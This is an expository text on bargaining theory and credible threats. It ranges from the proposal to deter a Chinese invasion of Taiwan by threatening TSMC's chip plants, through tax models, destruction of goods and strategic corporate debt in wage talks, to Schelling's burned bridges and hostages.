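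In "Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan" (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris doubt that the United States could still stop a Chinese invasion. They quote a Chinese analyst who says the army aims to succeed within 14 hours, before American and Japanese forces could respond. So they want to make Taiwan not worth taking, by threatening to destroy the plants of the chipmaker TSMC if China invades. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, and without TSMC its high-tech industries would stall in the middle of a war.

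The plan also includes better defensive weapons, preparations for guerrilla resistance and economic sanctions. McKinney and Harris admit that none of these threats would be enough alone. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) recalls that the idea came partly from a Chinese science-fiction series in which Earth can deter alien invaders by threatening to reveal both worlds' locations to hostile civilisations.

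In terms of the model, China has reason to invade if p − cA exceeds the value its leaders place on the status quo. The threat to destroy the plants adds k to the cost of war, so it changes China's decision only if invading looks worthwhile without the threat but not with it. McKinney and Harris also want to make the status quo more acceptable to Beijing, for instance by having Washington restate that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

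Several critics think that losing Taiwan's chip plants would add too little to the cost of an invasion to matter to China. In the *Broken Nest* podcast (McKinney, Harris and Chan 2022), Chan, a US Air Force strategist, argued that Xi Jinping had already accepted heavy economic costs for political ends, as in the crackdown on Hong Kong, and would worry more about losing food and fuel than chips. Cliff (2022), in the podcast's second part, largely agreed. He argued that a war would probably end China's exports to the United States and Japan, worth more than $600 billion a year, and that the loss of the chip plants would be relatively minor by comparison. He added that the value of unification to Beijing is almost entirely symbolic, so nobody can calculate what losses its leaders would accept.

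David Sacks similarly argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if the island were poor and agrarian. McKinney replies that China has also wanted Taiwan for 75 years without invading, because the costs outweighed the benefits. Chan himself cited economic costs as one reason China had not invaded. Costs therefore seem to deter Beijing, but the loss of TSMC would probably matter only if the decision whether to invade were already close.

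Another objection is that an invasion would stop the plants anyway. Sacks points out that they depend on American machinery and support, which the United States could withhold. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, told parliament that China might capture the "golden hen" but would get no golden eggs, Gizmodo reported. If so, the loss of the chips is already part of cA, and the threat adds little. McKinney thinks Chinese engineers would eventually get captured plants working well enough, as they have with an older generation of machines. The threat would then add the difference between losing the plants for some years and losing them permanently.

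Critics also object that carrying out the threat would hurt Taiwan and its friends. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defence, said that losing TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion within a year, according to TechSpot. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous economic damage in any case. But if the war would wreck chip production anyway, sabotage would also add little to China's losses. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead.

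The threat can do harm before it is carried out. Sacks describes how Chinese officials and state media accused Washington of secretly planning the destruction of Taiwan, and he fears that such talk makes the Taiwanese less willing to resist. Under the equal-split formula, if weaker resistance raised China's chance of winning by 0.05, the threat would have to add 0.1 to China's costs just to offset it.

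The hardest problem is making the threat credible. If the invasion succeeded, the Taiwanese would have to live with the loss of their most valuable industry, so their leaders would have good reason to spare it. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once an invasion had begun. They cite Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded in the Second World War. Germany never did, but it could also buy the ore while at peace with Sweden, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

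Taiwan's government has not embraced the idea, and Taiwan News reported in October 2022 that Chen denied any plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. A more believable version of the threat emerged in 2024, when a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral cited anonymous sources as saying that the Dutch company ASML can remotely shut off the machines it supplies to TSMC for printing the most advanced chips. McKinney sees advantages in this because a shutdown is less likely than explosives to happen by accident, and because it involves a foreign company and government that wouldn't have to live under Chinese rule afterwards. But the signal has to reach the machines, and China could cut the 15 undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet.

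Beijing could also weaken the threat by promising to treat the plants well. *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reports that a Beijing-linked social media account has proposed guaranteeing TSMC's autonomy after unification. If the Taiwanese believed such a promise, they would have more to lose by destroying the plants.

The threat also depends on China still needing Taiwan's chips. McKinney warns that American export controls push China to find substitutes, which would leave it with less to lose if a war cut off the supply. If China fails to find substitutes, the controls give it more reason to seize the plants.

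Some production is moving abroad. Taiwanese companies committed $250 billion to American chip and AI industries under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. TSMC later announced a further $100 billion, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the government wants to keep the most advanced technology at home. Plants in Arizona would reduce the harm to Taiwan's allies if the plants in Taiwan were lost, but might also give those allies less reason to defend the island.

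### Taxing people who can stop working

A minority facing a hostile majority is in a similar position to a country that expects to lose a war. Kurz and Aumann (1977), in *Power and Taxes*, study a democracy in which a majority sets taxes but each citizen has some protection against arbitrary seizure of income. Osborne (1984), in *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?*, explains that although a majority can tax everyone else at any rate up to 100%, the minority is protected by its ability to destroy what it has, in effect by going on strike. Nobody carries out these threats in equilibrium, but they determine the compromise.

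Striking is the minority's best threat for the same reason that burning on defeat was B's best threat. The minority would lose its income anyway, so it loses nothing more by destroying it, and the majority is left with only its own income.

To find the compromise, Kurz and Aumann use the method that Kohlberg and Neyman applied to regulators. One can picture the citizens joining a group one by one in random order, with each of them getting the average amount that they add to what the group can secure. If people care only about money, and there are very many of them, the calculation is short:

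- During the first half of the process the group is a minority. It can secure nothing, so a newcomer adds nothing.
- During the second half the group is a majority, but the people outside it would destroy their incomes. A newcomer therefore adds exactly their own income.
- The person who turns the minority into a majority adds all the income of the group so far, which is half the national total. Everyone has the same chance of being that person.

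Each citizen therefore ends up with half their own income plus half the average income, which amounts to a 50% tax with an equal refund for everybody. If the average income is 4, someone who earns 10 ends up with 7 and someone who earns nothing gets 2. If the minority could not destroy its income by striking, a majority could take everything, so newcomers in the second half would add nothing either. Everyone would then end up with the average income, and the tax rate would be 100% instead of 50%.

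People who dislike risk pay more. Let y be a person's income, x what they have after tax, u(x) the utility of x, with u(0) = 0, and u′(x) the utility of one extra unit. The tax is then

y − x = u(x)/u′(x) − C,

where C is the same for everyone and makes the taxes add up to zero. The ratio u/u′ measures how much a person fears ruin. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything only for a gain of at least $50 has a ratio of $50,000. Such fear is a weakness in bargaining with a majority that can take all one has.

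The marginal rate, which is the tax on an extra unit of income, is

1 − 1/(2 + G), where G = −u(x)u″(x)/u′(x)².

G is zero if people care only about money and positive if each extra unit of money matters less to them than the last. The rate is therefore never below 50%. If utility is the square root of income, for example, the rate is 67%.

### Why land bears more tax than labour

Osborne asked what happens when people own something they cannot destroy. Workers can withhold their labour, but landowners can at most destroy the year's crop, and a majority can take the land and farm it. He also considered rules that require more than a simple majority to impose taxes. If the required fraction of the votes is α, the rest can tax a group with less than 1 − α, while a group with between 1 − α and α can neither tax others nor be taxed.

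In a simplified version, people care only about money, and land and labour produce income separately. A newcomer's labour adds to what the group can secure once the group is too large for others to tax, which holds for a fraction α of the process. The newcomer's land adds something only while the group is between 1 − α and α of the population, because a larger group can seize all the land without the owner's help. The tax rate is therefore 1 − α on labour and 2(1 − α) on land. If taxing requires a bare majority, the rates are 50% on labour and 100% on land, and if it requires two-thirds, they are 33% and 67%.

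Osborne's full model allows for attitudes to risk and for the need to combine land with labour. He derives exact rates for utility of the Cobb-Douglas form, in which utility is proportional to labour raised to one power times land raised to another. Let ω be the power on land and β the sum of the two powers, both between 0 and 1, and define

R = 2α − 1 and L = R + (1 − α^(1 − ω))/(1 − ω).

The rules are then

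tax on labour = 1 − βL/(1 − (1 − β)L),

tax on land = 1 − βR/(1 − (1 − β)L).

L is always greater than R, so land bears the higher rate. If owners could destroy both goods, the rate on each would be (1 − α)/(1 − (1 − β)α). With ω = 1/2 and β = 3/4, the rates are as follows.

| Share of votes needed to tax | Labour | Land | Either good, if owners could destroy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Just over half** | 49% | 100% | 57% |
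| **Two-thirds** | 36% | 70% | 40% |

Workers benefit when landowners cannot destroy their land. A majority that has seized all the land has more of it per worker, so each additional worker is worth more to the majority. It therefore taxes labour less than it would if owners could destroy both land and labour.

Economists have long recommended taxing land heavily because the tax does not reduce the amount of land, so a high land tax is weak evidence that threats determine taxes. The model also assumes that members of a minority can coordinate a strike. In practice, a single worker who stops working loses a wage and hardly affects the majority, so each worker has a reason to leave the striking to others.

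Osborne finds that people with more voting weight pay less tax at every level of wealth, although the marginal rates stay the same. He also considers voting weight that grows with wealth. In the cases he could solve, taxes are progressive if voting weight grows less than proportionally to wealth, but the poor pay taxes and the rich receive subsidies if it grows more than proportionally.

Votes matter here because a majority can keep for itself what it takes from the minority. In *Power and Public Goods*, Aumann, Kurz and Neyman (1987) consider goods that everyone enjoys once they exist, such as public libraries and television programmes, and find that the mix of goods does not depend on who can vote. The model predicts the same number of libraries whether only television fans or only book lovers have the vote. A group with just over half the people is much like the group with just under half,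 and both enjoy the same libraries and programmes, so neither can threaten to leave the other much worse off than itself. The right to vote would matter again if the majority could shut the minority out of the libraries.

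## Destroying wealth before a deal is made

Unlike the threatened strikes in Kurz and Aumann's model of taxation, destroying wealth in advance causes a loss even when the parties agree. The destroyer can still gain if the destruction removes only the deals that the other side likes best, or if it makes the remaining goods scarce enough to raise their price. Companies can get a similar advantage in wage talks by borrowing, which destroys nothing unless they go bankrupt.

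### Cutting away the other side's best deals

In Dasgupta and Maskin's neglected machinery example, a union and a firm's managers bargain over working hours and total wages. The workers want pay and free time, and the managers want profit. Each unit of labour produces one unit of output, as long as the firm has enough working machines. If the talks fail, both sides get zero. The Pareto frontier is the line v = 1 − 2u, where u is the union's utility and v is the firm's profit. The most profitable deals combine long hours with low pay, so they need the most machines.

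Suppose that the union lets the machines decay until they can use only 80% of the labour that the workers could supply. The highest possible profit falls from 1 to 0.8, but every deal that gives the union at least 0.2 remains possible. Management can respond by switching to a technology that produces nothing unless the workers supply at least 80% of the labour they could. The union's highest possible utility then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but every deal that gives the union 0.2 or less remains possible. Each side can therefore destroy the deals that the other likes best without losing any that it wants.

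Dasgupta and Maskin model the talks as alternating moves to see how this power affects the outcome. At each move, a party may delete part of the feasible set, up to a small maximum area, and then proposes one of the remaining deals. The other party either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and makes the next move. Both parties know all this, and each prefers to receive a given payoff sooner. Because the disagreement point stays fixed, a party that refuses an offer risks losing good deals but does not face a worse outcome if the talks break down.

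Dasgupta and Maskin solve the game by working backwards from the point where neither party has anything left to gain by deleting more.

1. Suppose that the remaining feasible set is a rectangle. One corner gives both parties the most that they can still get, so whoever moves next proposes that corner and the other accepts.
2. Suppose instead that it is party 2's turn, and that one more cut at party 1's favourite end of the frontier would leave a rectangle. Party 2 makes the cut and proposes the corner. Party 1 accepts, because it cannot do better by waiting.
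3. One move earlier, party 1 makes a full-sized cut at party 2's favourite end. If it cut less, party 2 could cut further into party 1's best deals on the next move and end up with more.
4. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move. At the start, both parties can therefore work out which rectangle they would reach if they kept cutting. The first party proposes its corner straight away, and the other accepts.

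The parties would make almost the same number of cuts, all of the same size, so they would remove almost equal areas from the two ends of the feasible set. The diagonal of the remaining rectangle divides it in half, so a ray from the disagreement point through the deal approximately bisects the area of the whole feasible set. The bisection becomes exact as the size of the cuts shrinks to zero. The parties waste nothing, because they agree in the first round, after the first party has made at most one small cut that removes only deals they were not going to choose.

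When the frontier is a straight line, as it is with money, the bisecting ray passes through its midpoint, so equal powers of destruction lead to the same deal as the Nash bargaining solution. The two can differ when the frontier has another shape. Suppose a union and a firm have 10 units to divide, both get nothing if they fail to agree, and a law limits the firm to 6. The Nash solution is still 5 each, because the law rules out only deals that the parties would not have chosen. Under Dasgupta and Maskin's rule, the union gets 5.8 and the firm 4.2, because the law has already removed some of the firm's best deals and the union needs fewer cuts to reduce the firm's share.

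This breaks Nash's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dasgupta and Maskin replace it with the condition that removing strips of equal area from the two ends of the feasible set should make neither party better off. Together with efficiency, symmetry and indifference to the scale of utility, this condition selects the same deal as the game of alternating cuts.

A party that can destroy more at each move gets a better deal. According to Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem, the ray then divides the feasible set in proportion to the parties' powers. If a union and a firm have 10 units to divide and no legal limit, a union with twice the firm's power would get about 6.7. But Dasgupta and Maskin's backward reasoning seems to imply a smaller advantage, because it requires the union to remove twice the area that the firm removes. With a straight frontier, this happens when the union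 gets about 5.9.

In real disputes, people often do destroy things before they agree. Dasgupta and Maskin mention the American bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki before Japan surrendered. They suggest that destruction happens because each side is unsure how much damage the other can do, and that strikes are partly a way of finding out. This might also explain why strikes can last so long. Negotiators can exchange offers within minutes, so uncertainty alone should not delay a deal for weeks, but it takes time to do enough damage to show what one is capable of. They do not develop a model of this idea.

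### Throwing goods away before a market opens

Aumann and Peleg (1974), in *A note on Gale's example*, showed that traders can end up better off by destroying their own goods. Unlike a union that neglects its employer's machines, these traders bear the initial loss themselves.

In their example, two traders, say an apple grower and a dairy farmer, have the same tastes and want the two goods in fairly even proportions.

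| | Grower brings | Farmer brings | Grower ends with | Farmer ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grower keeps all the apples** | 20 apples | 10 butter | 4 apples, 2 butter | 16 apples, 8 butter |
| **Grower throws half away** | 10 apples | 10 butter | 5 apples, 5 butter | 5 apples, 5 butter |

With 20 apples on the market, a unit of butter trades for eight apples, so the grower's whole crop is worth 2.5 units of butter. With 10 apples, butter and apples trade one for one, so the smaller crop is worth 10 units. The grower ends up with more of both goods.

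In *Short sales, destruction of resources, welfare*, Kokonas and Polemarchakis (2015) compare the grower to a monopolist who restricts supply to raise the price. They point out that the original outcome was efficient, so the grower can gain only at somebody else's expense. The grower gains one apple and three units of butter, while the farmer loses eleven apples and three units of butter.

The grower has to destroy the apples because both traders accept whatever price the market sets. If the two could negotiate directly, a believable threat to throw the apples away might be enough. They could split everything evenly, with 10 apples and 5 units of butter each, which is better for both than the outcome after the grower destroys half the crop.

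The "Gale" in the title is the mathematician David Gale, whose 1974 example involved a gift. Kang and Rasmusen (2016), in *The Transfer Paradox*, give a version with round numbers. Countries 1 and 2 have 100 apples each, and country 3 has 200 units of butter. Country 1 mostly wants butter and country 2 mostly wants apples. At first, apples and butter trade one for one, and country 1 consumes 20 apples and 80 units of butter. Country 1 then gives 20 apples to country 2, which spends little of its new wealth on butter, so demand for butter falls and its price halves. Country 1 ends up with about 27 apples and 107 units of butter, and country 2 gains as well. Both gains come from country 3, whose consumption falls from 100 units of each good to about 67.

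A gift wastes nothing, but the giver usually gains from it only if there is a third party to exploit. Kang and Rasmusen explain that with only two countries, the giver can gain only if the market has more than one possible equilibrium. Aumann and Peleg's grower, who destroys goods instead of giving them away, needs only one trading partner to gain.

In unusual conditions, destruction can benefit everyone. Kokonas and Polemarchakis describe two people who face opposite risks and would like to insure each other. Each will have 2 units to consume in one of two equally likely futures and 1 unit in the other. They can trade only two assets, which have identical payouts and so are useless for insurance. Destroying a tiny part of one asset's payout in one future makes the assets different, so the two people can trade them and each get about 1.5 units in either future.

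However, the trades have to be very large. If each asset pays 1 unit and the destroyed part is 0.005, one person has to sell about 200 units of an asset of which only one unit exists. This requires short selling, or selling assets one does not own. Kokonas and Polemarchakis prove that if the rules forbid short selling, destruction can no longer benefit everyone, although an individual may still profit at others' expense.

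### Why hiding goods is usually better than destroying them

A trader who gains by making goods scarce could keep some at home instead of destroying them. Lahiri (2008), in *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments*, compares the two tactics in markets where preferences are **quasi-linear**, meaning that each extra unit of money is worth the same to a person however much they have.

Suppose a seller has six units of a good and a buyer has none. Each values the first two units at 10 apiece and any further units at 1 apiece. The table includes both the money each person has gained and the value of the goods they keep.

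| What the seller does | Price | Seller | Buyer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brings all six units** | 1 | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| **Destroys three** | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Hides three** | 10 | 33 to 42 | 0 | 33 to 42 |

The seller gains 6 by destroying three units, and the buyer loses 18. Hiding the units raises the price just as much and lets the seller use them afterwards. The seller's exact payoff depends on how many of the other three units the buyer takes. Destruction therefore makes sense mainly for sellers who have nowhere to hide their goods, or who can't convince buyers that they will keep hidden goods off the market.

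Hiding is also harder to prevent. Andrew Postlewaite's *Manipulation via Endowments* (1979) considers rules for reallocating people's goods that always produce an efficient result and never leave anyone worse off than if they had not taken part. It proves that under every such rule, there is some situation in which somebody gains by hiding goods, letting the rule operate on the rest, and then using what they hid. Yi's *Manipulation via Withholding* (1991) shows that the same is true of every efficient rule, even one that makes some people worse off. The result also holds if people can recover only part of what they hid.

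According to Lahiri, Postlewaite's work also shows that traders can manipulate a competitive market by destroying goods, and Lahiri's example of the six units shows that this remains true with quasi-linear preferences. But some efficient rules can't be manipulated this way. Under what Lahiri calls the dictatorial allocation, one trader takes all the gains from trade, and everyone else gets exactly what their own goods were worth to them. Any other trader who destroys goods therefore gets less, and the favoured trader who does so has less to gain from trade.

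Suppose the favoured trader values every unit at 2. Another trader owns two units, and values the first at 1 and the second at 0.5. That trader gets 1.5 by bringing both units to the market and only 1 by destroying one. But the trader gets 2 by hiding one, because the unit on the market brings 1 and the hidden unit is still worth 1 to use. Lahiri presents the dictatorial allocation as an exception for quasi-linear preferences. The argument seems to apply more widely, though, because it requires only that having more goods never makes people worse off.

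Few people would accept a rule that gives one trader all the gains, so its immunity to destruction has limited practical use. Auctions can be vulnerable too. Muto and Shirata (2017), in *Manipulation via endowments in auctions with multiple goods*, found that in general there is no way to allocate goods well when buyers can lie about what the goods are worth to them and the seller can secretly destroy some.

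Exaggerating what one owns is easier to deal with than hiding it, because people cannot easily prove that they have hidden nothing. Thomson (2010), in *Borrowing-proofness of the Lindahl rule in Kolm triangle economies*, notes that a planner who suspects people of claiming goods they do not have can ask for proof of ownership.

### Borrowing before wage talks

A company can borrow to reduce the amount it bargains over with its workers, without hiding or destroying anything. Suppose a firm has 100 to divide and would split it equally with its union. Before the talks, the owners borrow 40 against the firm's income and pay it to themselves. After the firm repays the lenders, 60 is left to split. The union gets 30, and the owners get 30 on top of the 40 they have already taken, for a total of 70 instead of 50.

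Borrowing helps the owners because they keep the 40 even if the talks fail, which raises their disagreement payoff from 0 to 40. If the surplus is split equally, their share is then (100 + 40 − 0)/2 = 70. The lenders would bear the loss if the talks failed.

Debt can destroy wealth by bankrupting the firm. Suppose the firm's income is equally likely to be 140 or 60, and the two sides bargain after learning which it is. If the firm cannot repay its debt in full, it goes bankrupt, which destroys its entire income. Lenders know this and lend only as much as they expect to get back on average.

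| Promised repayment | Loan | Owners' average | Union's average | Average loss from bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 | 55 | 15 | 30 |

The owners do best by promising 60, the most the firm can repay in a bad year. If they promise 80, the union loses another 5 but the owners lose 25, because lenders lend less to allow for the risk of bankruptcy.

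Bronars and Deere (1991), in *The Threat of Unionization, the Use of Debt*, argue that American firms use debt in this way. A US firm cannot legally forbid its workers from trying to form a union, but it can borrow to reduce the funds that a future union could claim. Qiu (2023) reports in *Debt Structure as a Strategic Bargaining Tool* that Bronars and Deere found higher **leverage** (debt relative to a firm's size) in industries where unions cover more of the workforce.

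That pattern could have another cause, because unions are more likely to organise in established, profitable firms and industries, which may be able to carry more debt anyway, as Matsa (2009) notes in *Capital Structure as a Strategic Variable*. Matsa found a similar pattern in a sample of mostly manufacturing firms from the 1970s to the 1990s. For every extra 10% of employees under collective bargaining, the ratio of debt to firm value was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points higher. A firm with half its workforce unionised had 15% to 20% more leverage than a typical firm without a union.

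To separate the effect of unions from the effect of being an established firm, Matsa then looked at changes in state laws. In the 1950s, several states adopted right-to-work laws, which forbid contracts that require employees to join a union or pay it dues. In the 1960s and early 1970s, some states repealed rules that sometimes let strikers claim unemployment benefits. Both changes weakened unions, so if firms had been borrowing to strengthen their position against unions, they should have borrowed less afterwards.

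After states passed right-to-work laws, the ratio of debt to firm value fell by up to half at firms whose workers were concentrated in those states, compared with similar firms elsewhere. After a state ended benefits for strikers, the ratio fell by up to a fifth at firms with unusually variable profits and hardly changed at firms with steady profits. Industries with few union members showed no such effects, which makes it less likely that better business conditions in those states caused the declines.

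The difference between variable and steady profits fits the theory. Variable profits make debt riskier for any firm. But at a firm with a union, spare cash in good years would also encourage the workers to ask for more, and debt payments use up some of that cash.

Cash has the opposite effect from debt. Matsa gives the example of Delta Air Lines, which built up its reserves to survive the slump in air travel after September 11, 2001. The reserves made it harder to persuade workers that the airline needed to cut costs, and by 2004 it was far behind its rivals in restructuring and in severe financial trouble. Klasa, Maxwell and Ortiz-Molina found in *The Strategic Use of Corporate Cash Holdings in Collective Bargaining* (2008) that unionised firms reduce their cash before labour negotiations, and that firms with more cash are more likely to face a strike.

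### Debt that lenders cannot easily forgive

If owners borrow to hold down wages, one would expect them to borrow more when their workers vote to form a union. Qiu reports that two earlier studies, by Lee and Mas in 2012 and Schmalz in 2015, found little average effect on total debt. Qiu confirmed this but found that firms changed the kind of debt they had.

Qiu studied 861 union elections at 436 American firms between 1992 and 2009, and compared firms where the union barely won with firms where it barely lost. These firms should be alike in other ways, because a few votes could have changed the result. In the three years after the election, a narrow union victory raised bonds and similar debt by 4.9% of the firm's assets and lowered bank debt by 5.5%, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

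The kind of debt matters because a threat of bankruptcy works only if the union believes it. A bank that might lose its money can agree to accept less, so a union may expect the bank to give way before the workers have to. Bondholders are harder to deal with because there are many of them, and an American law of 1939 requires every one to agree before a firm can change the interest, principal or due date of a public bond. A firm that owes money to bondholders has therefore committed itself, much like Schelling's house-buyer with his bet.

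Firms that continued to borrow from banks also made their debt harder to renegotiate by spreading loans across more lenders. After a narrow union victory, the average new bank loan had 2.7 more lenders, an increase of about 35%.

Bankruptcy frightens American unions because a court can let the firm change or cancel its contract with them. Qiu cites a study of large public companies that went bankrupt between 2001 and 2007, in which every firm that asked to reject its union contract was able to do so. In 2006 a court let Delta end its pilots' pension plan, which cost the pilots more than $2 billion in benefits. The shift towards bonds was larger at firms with underfunded pensions, whose workers had more to lose from bankruptcy, and at firms with low profits, where the threat of bankruptcy is easier to believe.

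Qiu considers several other explanations for the shift:

- **Cheaper bonds.** Firms might choose bonds because a union makes bank loans more expensive. Bank loans do cost 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more after a union wins, but there is also evidence that investors mark down the firm's bonds, so it is unclear which kind of debt becomes relatively cheaper.
- **Reluctant banks.** Banks might lend less because they expect unions to side with shareholders against them if the firm gets into trouble. The shift towards bonds should then be larger where workers own more of the company's shares. Qiu found that it was smaller.
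- **Longer loans.** Firms might want bonds because they usually fall due later than bank loans, which would help a firm survive a strike. But Qiu found no change in how long firms borrowed for.

These checks make the bargaining explanation more plausible, but the workers eligible to vote made up only 3.7% of the firm's employees on average. Moving about 5% of a company's assets from one kind of debt to another seems a large response to such a small group, unless managers expected other workers to follow.

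### How debt can weaken a firm in a strike

Debt reduces what the union can bargain over, but it also gives the firm a deadline. During a 2019 strike at General Motors, the rating agency Moody's warned that the company's debt could be downgraded to junk if the strike lasted more than a week or two. General Motors had a lot of debt, much of it due within months, and it urged the union to bargain around the clock.

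*Resilience in Collective Bargaining* (Avenancio-León, Piccolo and Pinto, 2025) includes both effects in a model of a strike where either workers or shareholders are chosen at random to make each offer. The firm earns less the longer the strike lasts, and it goes bankrupt if it cannot pay its debt on time. Shareholders are more patient than workers, so they benefit from being able to threaten a long strike, but that threat is not credible if the firm has a large debt due soon. In the example with 100 to divide, the owners who borrow 40 would have done better not to borrow if the debt left them so vulnerable that the union could take more than 50 of the remaining 60.

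According to the model, owners who face a stronger union may want more debt or less, but for any given amount they want to repay it later. Avenancio-León and colleagues tested this on five states that adopted right-to-work laws after about 2011, using data on firms from 2007 to 2019. As the model predicts, firms moved to debt with earlier due dates once the laws weakened the unions. The change was larger in highly unionised industries and at firms that would find a strike more costly. The cost of borrowing did not change much, so the firms were probably not just responding to better terms from lenders.

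This is hard to reconcile with Qiu's finding that union victories had no effect on due dates. The two studies cover different events. A right-to-work law affects every union in a state for years, while most of the elections Qiu studied concerned a small part of one company. Firms may also have more than one way to prepare for a dispute and choose whichever is cheapest at the time.

Another study of American firms, *Right‐to‐Work Laws and Financial Leverage*, finds that unionised firms use high leverage mainly in states without right-to-work laws. One would expect this, since unions are stronger in those states and owners have more to gain by resisting them.

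Unions prepare for disputes too. Avenancio-León and colleagues found that after right-to-work laws reduced union membership, large unions raised fees per member and small ones borrowed more. In *Capital structure and reversible bargaining tools*, Di Giuli, Matta and Romec argue that unions can also respond to a firm's debt with pressure they can later withdraw, such as a shareholder proposal. As with threats of strikes and blacklists, each side's preparations may partly cancel the other's while both bear the cost.

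Unions might also lead firms to borrow less. A firm that cannot easily cut wages or jobs has fixed costs that resemble debt, so it may avoid adding real debt. *Employment Flexibility and Capital Structure* calls this the operating-leverage explanation and contrasts it with the strategic use of debt. If this explanation is right, firms should borrow more when unions weaken. Matsa found the opposite for the 1950s, which suggests that the bargaining motive was stronger then. Where the two motives are about equally strong, total debt might not change, as in the studies of union elections.

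Most of this evidence concerns how much firms borrow and includes little on whether borrowing lowers wages. Qiu cites Michaels, Page and Whited (2019), who found that wages are lower at firms with more leverage and also fall within a firm as its leverage rises. Avenancio-León and colleagues cite a study finding that airlines in financial distress won larger wage concessions. But a distressed airline has less money, and its workers might accept a pay cut for that reason even if the airline had not borrowed to put pressure on them. Employers make the same argument to arbitrators when they say they cannot afford a raise.

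## Burned bridges and hostages

A party that might not carry out its threats can gain by removing the options that would tempt it to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it gives up its retreat. A firm that owes money to scattered bondholders has given up the chance to renegotiate its debt, which can help it in wage talks. Neither move harms the other side. Under the equal-split formula, a party that worsens only its own fallback gets a worse deal, but that result relies on Nash's assumption that the parties would carry out their threats.

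### How losing a retreat changes the enemy's choice

Suppose an army holds land worth 10 to either side, with a river at its back. The enemy decides whether to attack, and the army then decides what to do. Payoffs are listed with the army's first.

- **With the bridge standing**
  - The enemy stays away: 10, 0
  - The enemy attacks
    - The army retreats: 0, 10
    - The army fights: −3, −2
- **With the bridge burned**
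  - The enemy stays away: 10, 0
  - The enemy attacks
    - The army fights: −3, −2

If the bridge is standing, the army will retreat from an attack, because retreating gets it 0 and fighting gets it −3. The enemy can work this out, so it attacks and takes the land. Once the bridge is gone, an attack means a battle, which leaves the enemy with −2. The enemy does better by staying away, and the army keeps all 10. Burning the bridge would be worthwhile even if the bridge were worth 9.

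The army must still prefer fighting to its remaining options, such as surrender. It fights if the payoff from surrendering is −5, but surrenders if the payoff is −1, which is worse than the 0 it could have got by retreating. The enemy needs an acceptable option too. Schelling warns in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an enemy without one may react like a trapped lion.

The union from the earlier example, which gets only 4 of the 10 units because it would rather take other jobs than strike, can also burn a bridge by letting the other job offers lapse. If striking is then its best option, the disagreement point moves from (2, 4) to (1, 1) and the union's share rises to 5. The union's fallback drops by 1, but the firm's drops by 3 because the union would now strike if talks failed. If the workers would rather sit idle than strike, letting the offers lapse lowers their share to 3.

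Schelling explains such tactics with the "last clear chance" doctrine from accident law. The doctrine applies when two people helped cause a crash, but one of them could still have prevented it after the other no longer could. A driver going too fast to stop leaves the last clear chance to the other driver, who has to yield. Likewise, a country that stations a small force with no means of escape leaves the decision about war to the attacker.

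### Visible, irreversible and first

The enemy has to know about the burned bridge before it decides whether to attack. If it attacks expecting the army to retreat, the two sides fight, and the army gets −3 instead of 0. A possible victim can sometimes exploit this need for communication by being unreachable. Schelling suggests a law, perhaps impractical, that would immediately confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom.

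The act also has to be hard to undo. If the army had boats hidden in the reeds, it could still retreat, and an enemy that knew about them would attack. The house-buyer's bet that he will not pay more than $16,000 has a similar weakness. Schelling points out that the seller can offer the other bettor a modest sum to cancel the bet, and can threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave that bettor with nothing. Bets with many people would be harder to cancel.

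Finally, the army has to burn the bridge before the enemy commits itself to attacking. Burning it later would only turn a safe retreat into a losing battle. The target of a threat can also protect itself by committing first. In Schelling's example, a police officer writes a car's licence number on a numbered ticket, which nobody can erase, before speaking to the driver. The driver then has no reason to threaten the officer, because the officer can no longer let the matter drop.

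Negotiators can burn their bridges by making concessions damaging to themselves. Schelling describes union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. They persuade their members that the company can afford $2, and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. The officials would then risk their own positions by accepting $1.60, and they may no longer be able to prevent a strike. The tactic works only if the members find out what the officials demanded and what they accepted, so a management without an audience of its own has reason to insist on secret talks.

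### Hostages taken and hostages given

A hostage can serve to extort money or to make a promise believable. In both cases somebody could lose something valuable, but the effects on the bargain are very different.

Suppose a thief takes a painting that its owner values at $100,000 and that nobody else would buy. Destroying it would cost the thief $5,000 in heavier expected punishment. If the thief has made a binding commitment to destroy the painting unless the owner pays, the theft moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−5,000, −100,000), with the thief's payoff first. With no new wealth to share, S is zero, and the equal-split formula gives a ransom of (−5,000 + 100,000)/2 = $47,500. Without that commitment, the thief would have no reason to destroy the painting after a refusal, and an owner who knew this would pay nothing. The owner must also believe that paying will bring the painting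 back. Schelling makes the same point about nuclear deterrence, where a threat of massive destruction may work only alongside an implicit promise to spare an enemy that complies.

Suppose a customer orders a machine that is useless to anyone else. The supplier has to build it before the customer pays, so the customer could then refuse to pay the agreed price and force the supplier to accept less.

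| | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| **No order** | 0 | 0 |
| **Customer keeps the promise** | 5 | 5 |
| **Customer breaks it, having given no hostage** | −4 | 8 |
| **Customer breaks it and loses a hostage worth 4** | −4 | 4 |

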